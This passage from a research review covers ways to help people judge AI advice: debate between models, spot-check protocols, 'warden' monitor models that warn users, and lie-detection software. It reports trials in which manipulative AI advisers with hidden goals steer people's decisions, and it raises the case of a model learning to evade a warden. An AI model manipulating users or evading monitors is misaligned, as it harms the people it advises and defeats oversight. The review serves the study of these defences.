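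Discussing the debate in groups did not improve people's accuracy. It rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. Collecting people's votes separately, without discussion, is simpler and seems to work at least as well.

### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a statistically significant drop), and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma's result is a reason not to assume that a weak model can replace a human judge. Even after the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the best human groups, probably because its training data included many of the facts.

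Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate therefore seems to help judges more when it gives them facts they lack than when they already have the facts and must reason about them.

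Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using only AI judges. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. In three of five model pairings, such as Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, the critic helped the weaker judge, mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument gave no measurable improvement over a single critique.

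Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently. If the rule holds for people, debate reduces the knowledge a judge needs but not the effort. A tired rater who treats the critic as one more opinion would gain little from the debate.

Judges can also make small checks instead of giving an overall verdict. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements. After the model has given its final answer, the organiser picks seven requirements at random and checks each against the records. If the schedule breaks five of the 20, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one problem, however persuasive the model is. If it breaks only one, her chance is 35%.

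More checks also give her more chances to make a mistake. If she wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of sound requirements, seven checks will lead her to reject a perfect schedule about 13% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can keep both kinds of error below a chosen limit, given how reliably a person carries out each one.

This is the clearest example of an aid that requires almost no skill at detecting deception, because the organiser never has to decide whether the model is honest. But it works only when a claim divides into parts that she can check against trustworthy records. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations without people, and they cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument and the judges' combined verdict was unreliable.

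### A second model that warns the user

In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, some of the 120 participants had a "warden", a second model that read their conversation with an AI adviser and could send them private warnings but not block anything. The adviser ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants made the decision a manipulative adviser was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

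The effect varied with the decision. The warden lowered the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points when people chose an investment, 39 when they decided which files a program could read, and 38 when they chose a business strategy. In the hiring task, the reduction was 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

Each participant also met honest advisers, and in those cases the warden made people 8.6 points less likely to reach the decision the advice supported. It sometimes flagged a fair discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. In the file task, people who acted on a false alarm often offered a safer alternative, such as sending a single file, so the 8.6-point figure probably overstates the harm in that task.

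Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that these rates stay the same whatever the share of manipulative advisers, and that losing a good decision is as bad as making a manipulated one.

| Manipulative advisers | Manipulated decisions prevented per 1,000 | Good decisions lost per 1,000 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 | 82 worse |
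| 50% | 175 | 43 | 132 better |

The warden breaks even when about 20% of advisers are manipulative. If only 1% are, it breaks even only if a manipulated decision is about 24 times as harmful as a lost good one. That ratio is plausible when a program requests access to all of someone's private files, but less plausible when someone is choosing a restaurant.

Both assumptions may be wrong. Participants met a manipulative adviser in half of their conversations, so they may have taken warnings more seriously than someone who sees mostly false alarms. The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain, because each group had only about 120 conversations with honest advisers. Still, the calculation is a reason to use a warden only for high-stakes decisions.

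A warden apparently doesn't need to be as capable as the model it monitors. In simulations with AI models in place of users, manipulative advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. Full explanations also protected the simulated users much better than a simple notice of risk. But the simulated users followed the warden more closely than people did, so these figures are a poor guide to how well it would protect people.

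Other trials confirm that live warnings can change decisions. In the AI Watchdog experiment, a cartoon dog barked when a second model detected manipulation. People followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions with these warnings and 71.7% without help. When they had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. The extra reflection this required may have annoyed them.

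Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Smith team that studied deception detectors, found a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, an interface called DISARM labelled the manipulative tactics in the model's replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what goal the replies might serve. People who saw DISARM shifted their beliefs towards the model's goal 78% less than people who didn't. Every participant faced a manipulative model, however, so the trial can't show whether DISARM would harm people who use an honest one.

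Twelve people tried an early version of DISARM. They mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic, but liked short labels under the messages. One felt the model was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A label that names something people have half noticed could teach them to recognise it next time, though the main trial did not test people afterwards without the interface.

### Machine lie detection for human statements

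Research on lies told by people gives more reason for caution about how judges use a machine's verdict. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an open language model from Google, on 1,536 true and false statements about people's weekend plans. It classified 66.9% of statements correctly, compared with 46.5% for people judging alone.

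When the researchers showed everyone the software's verdict, accuracy rose only to 56.5%, because people accepted just 40% of its "lie" verdicts. When people could buy the verdict for five pence, about a third did, and they accepted 85% of the "lie" verdicts. This suggests that people who don't ask for help largely ignore it.

Some of this reluctance would be sensible outside the laboratory. The software flagged 81% of lies but also 47% of true statements. If only 5% of statements were lies, about 8% of the statements it flagged would be lies. But participants knew that half of the statements were lies and earned a bonus for a correct verdict, so their reluctance reduced their earnings.

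People also override much better software. In *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors because they don't want to accuse*, Setionago (2026) reports an experiment by Loconte and colleagues in which 373 people saw an AI's verdict on each of ten written statements before giving their own. Those whose AI was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. The more confidently it called a statement a lie, the more they moved towards believing the statement. They were not paid for accuracy, which may have made them more willing to trust their own impressions.

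The people in the warden trial seem to have been more willing to act on a warning, possibly because rejecting a chatbot's advice doesn't risk insulting or harming an innocent person, as calling someone a liar does. If so, experiments on human lies may understate how well warnings about AI will work. No experiment has directly compared warnings about human liars with warnings about AI.

General-purpose models are no better than people at judging human statements. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge 700 statements from interviews, court cases and hotel reviews. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and 54.5% when they could consult research papers on a theory of deception. The choice of theory affected their bias far more than their accuracy. They judged 32% of statements honest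 after consulting work on verifiable details, and 88% after consulting work on truth-default theory.

That accuracy is almost exactly Bond and DePaulo's figure for people. The match suggests that a short statement often contains too little evidence for any judge. Software trained on one type of statement can do better on that type, but a warden built from a general model probably can't tell whether someone is lying just by reading what they say. The wardens above had an easier job because they could see pressure tactics and often the facts of the decision.

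### The dependence problem

Users who rely on an aid may lose the practice they need to notice when it fails. The AI Watchdog results show how this could happen. The warnings made people less likely to follow manipulative suggestions, but no more likely to flag manipulation themselves or to report being aware of it. About 80% of participants flagged nothing. They seem to have acted on the warnings without learning to recognise what triggered them, and might have been as easy to steer as before if the warnings stopped.

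Users may not notice the loss while the aid works. Suppose a warden flags 80% of manipulative advice, and an attentive user notices 30% of what it misses. Together they catch 86%. If she stops paying attention, they catch 80%, and she would hardly notice the difference. Now suppose a new model learns to evade the warden, which then flags only 20%. Together they would catch 44% if she were still attentive, but only 20% if she were not.

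She would also have no obvious sign that anything had changed, because a warden gives no warning both when it misses a manipulation and when there is none to find. Unlike a calculator, a warden also faces an opponent that may be trying to make it fail.

Nobody has shown that wardens cause lasting dependence. In an experiment by Rani and colleagues, people's unaided judgement of news worsened over four weeks with an AI, which suggests dependence, but the experiment had no comparison group without AI. People may also have little unaided skill to lose, in which case a warden that works most of the time leaves them much better off. That seems right for most users, but it is less reassuring for auditors and other specialists, who are supposed to notice when automatic tools fail.

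Organisations can reduce the risk by testing the warden and the user separately. They can plant known examples of manipulation in ordinary work and count how many the warden flags, then withhold its warnings and count how many the user notices. The examples would also give the user some practice. Organisations would need to plant enough of them to get a useful result, but too many would waste the user's time and make her suspicious of honest answers.

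Using different models for the adviser and the aid should also help, because copies of the same model may share blind spots. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical AI judges, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often. Both models in the warden trial came from Google's Gemini family, so the warden might have found it easier or harder to catch a manipulative adviser that ran on another company's model.

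To test dependence directly, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months with a warden, with a warden that first asks for their own judgement, or with no warden. They would then let the warden fail without telling anyone and compare how long each group took to notice.
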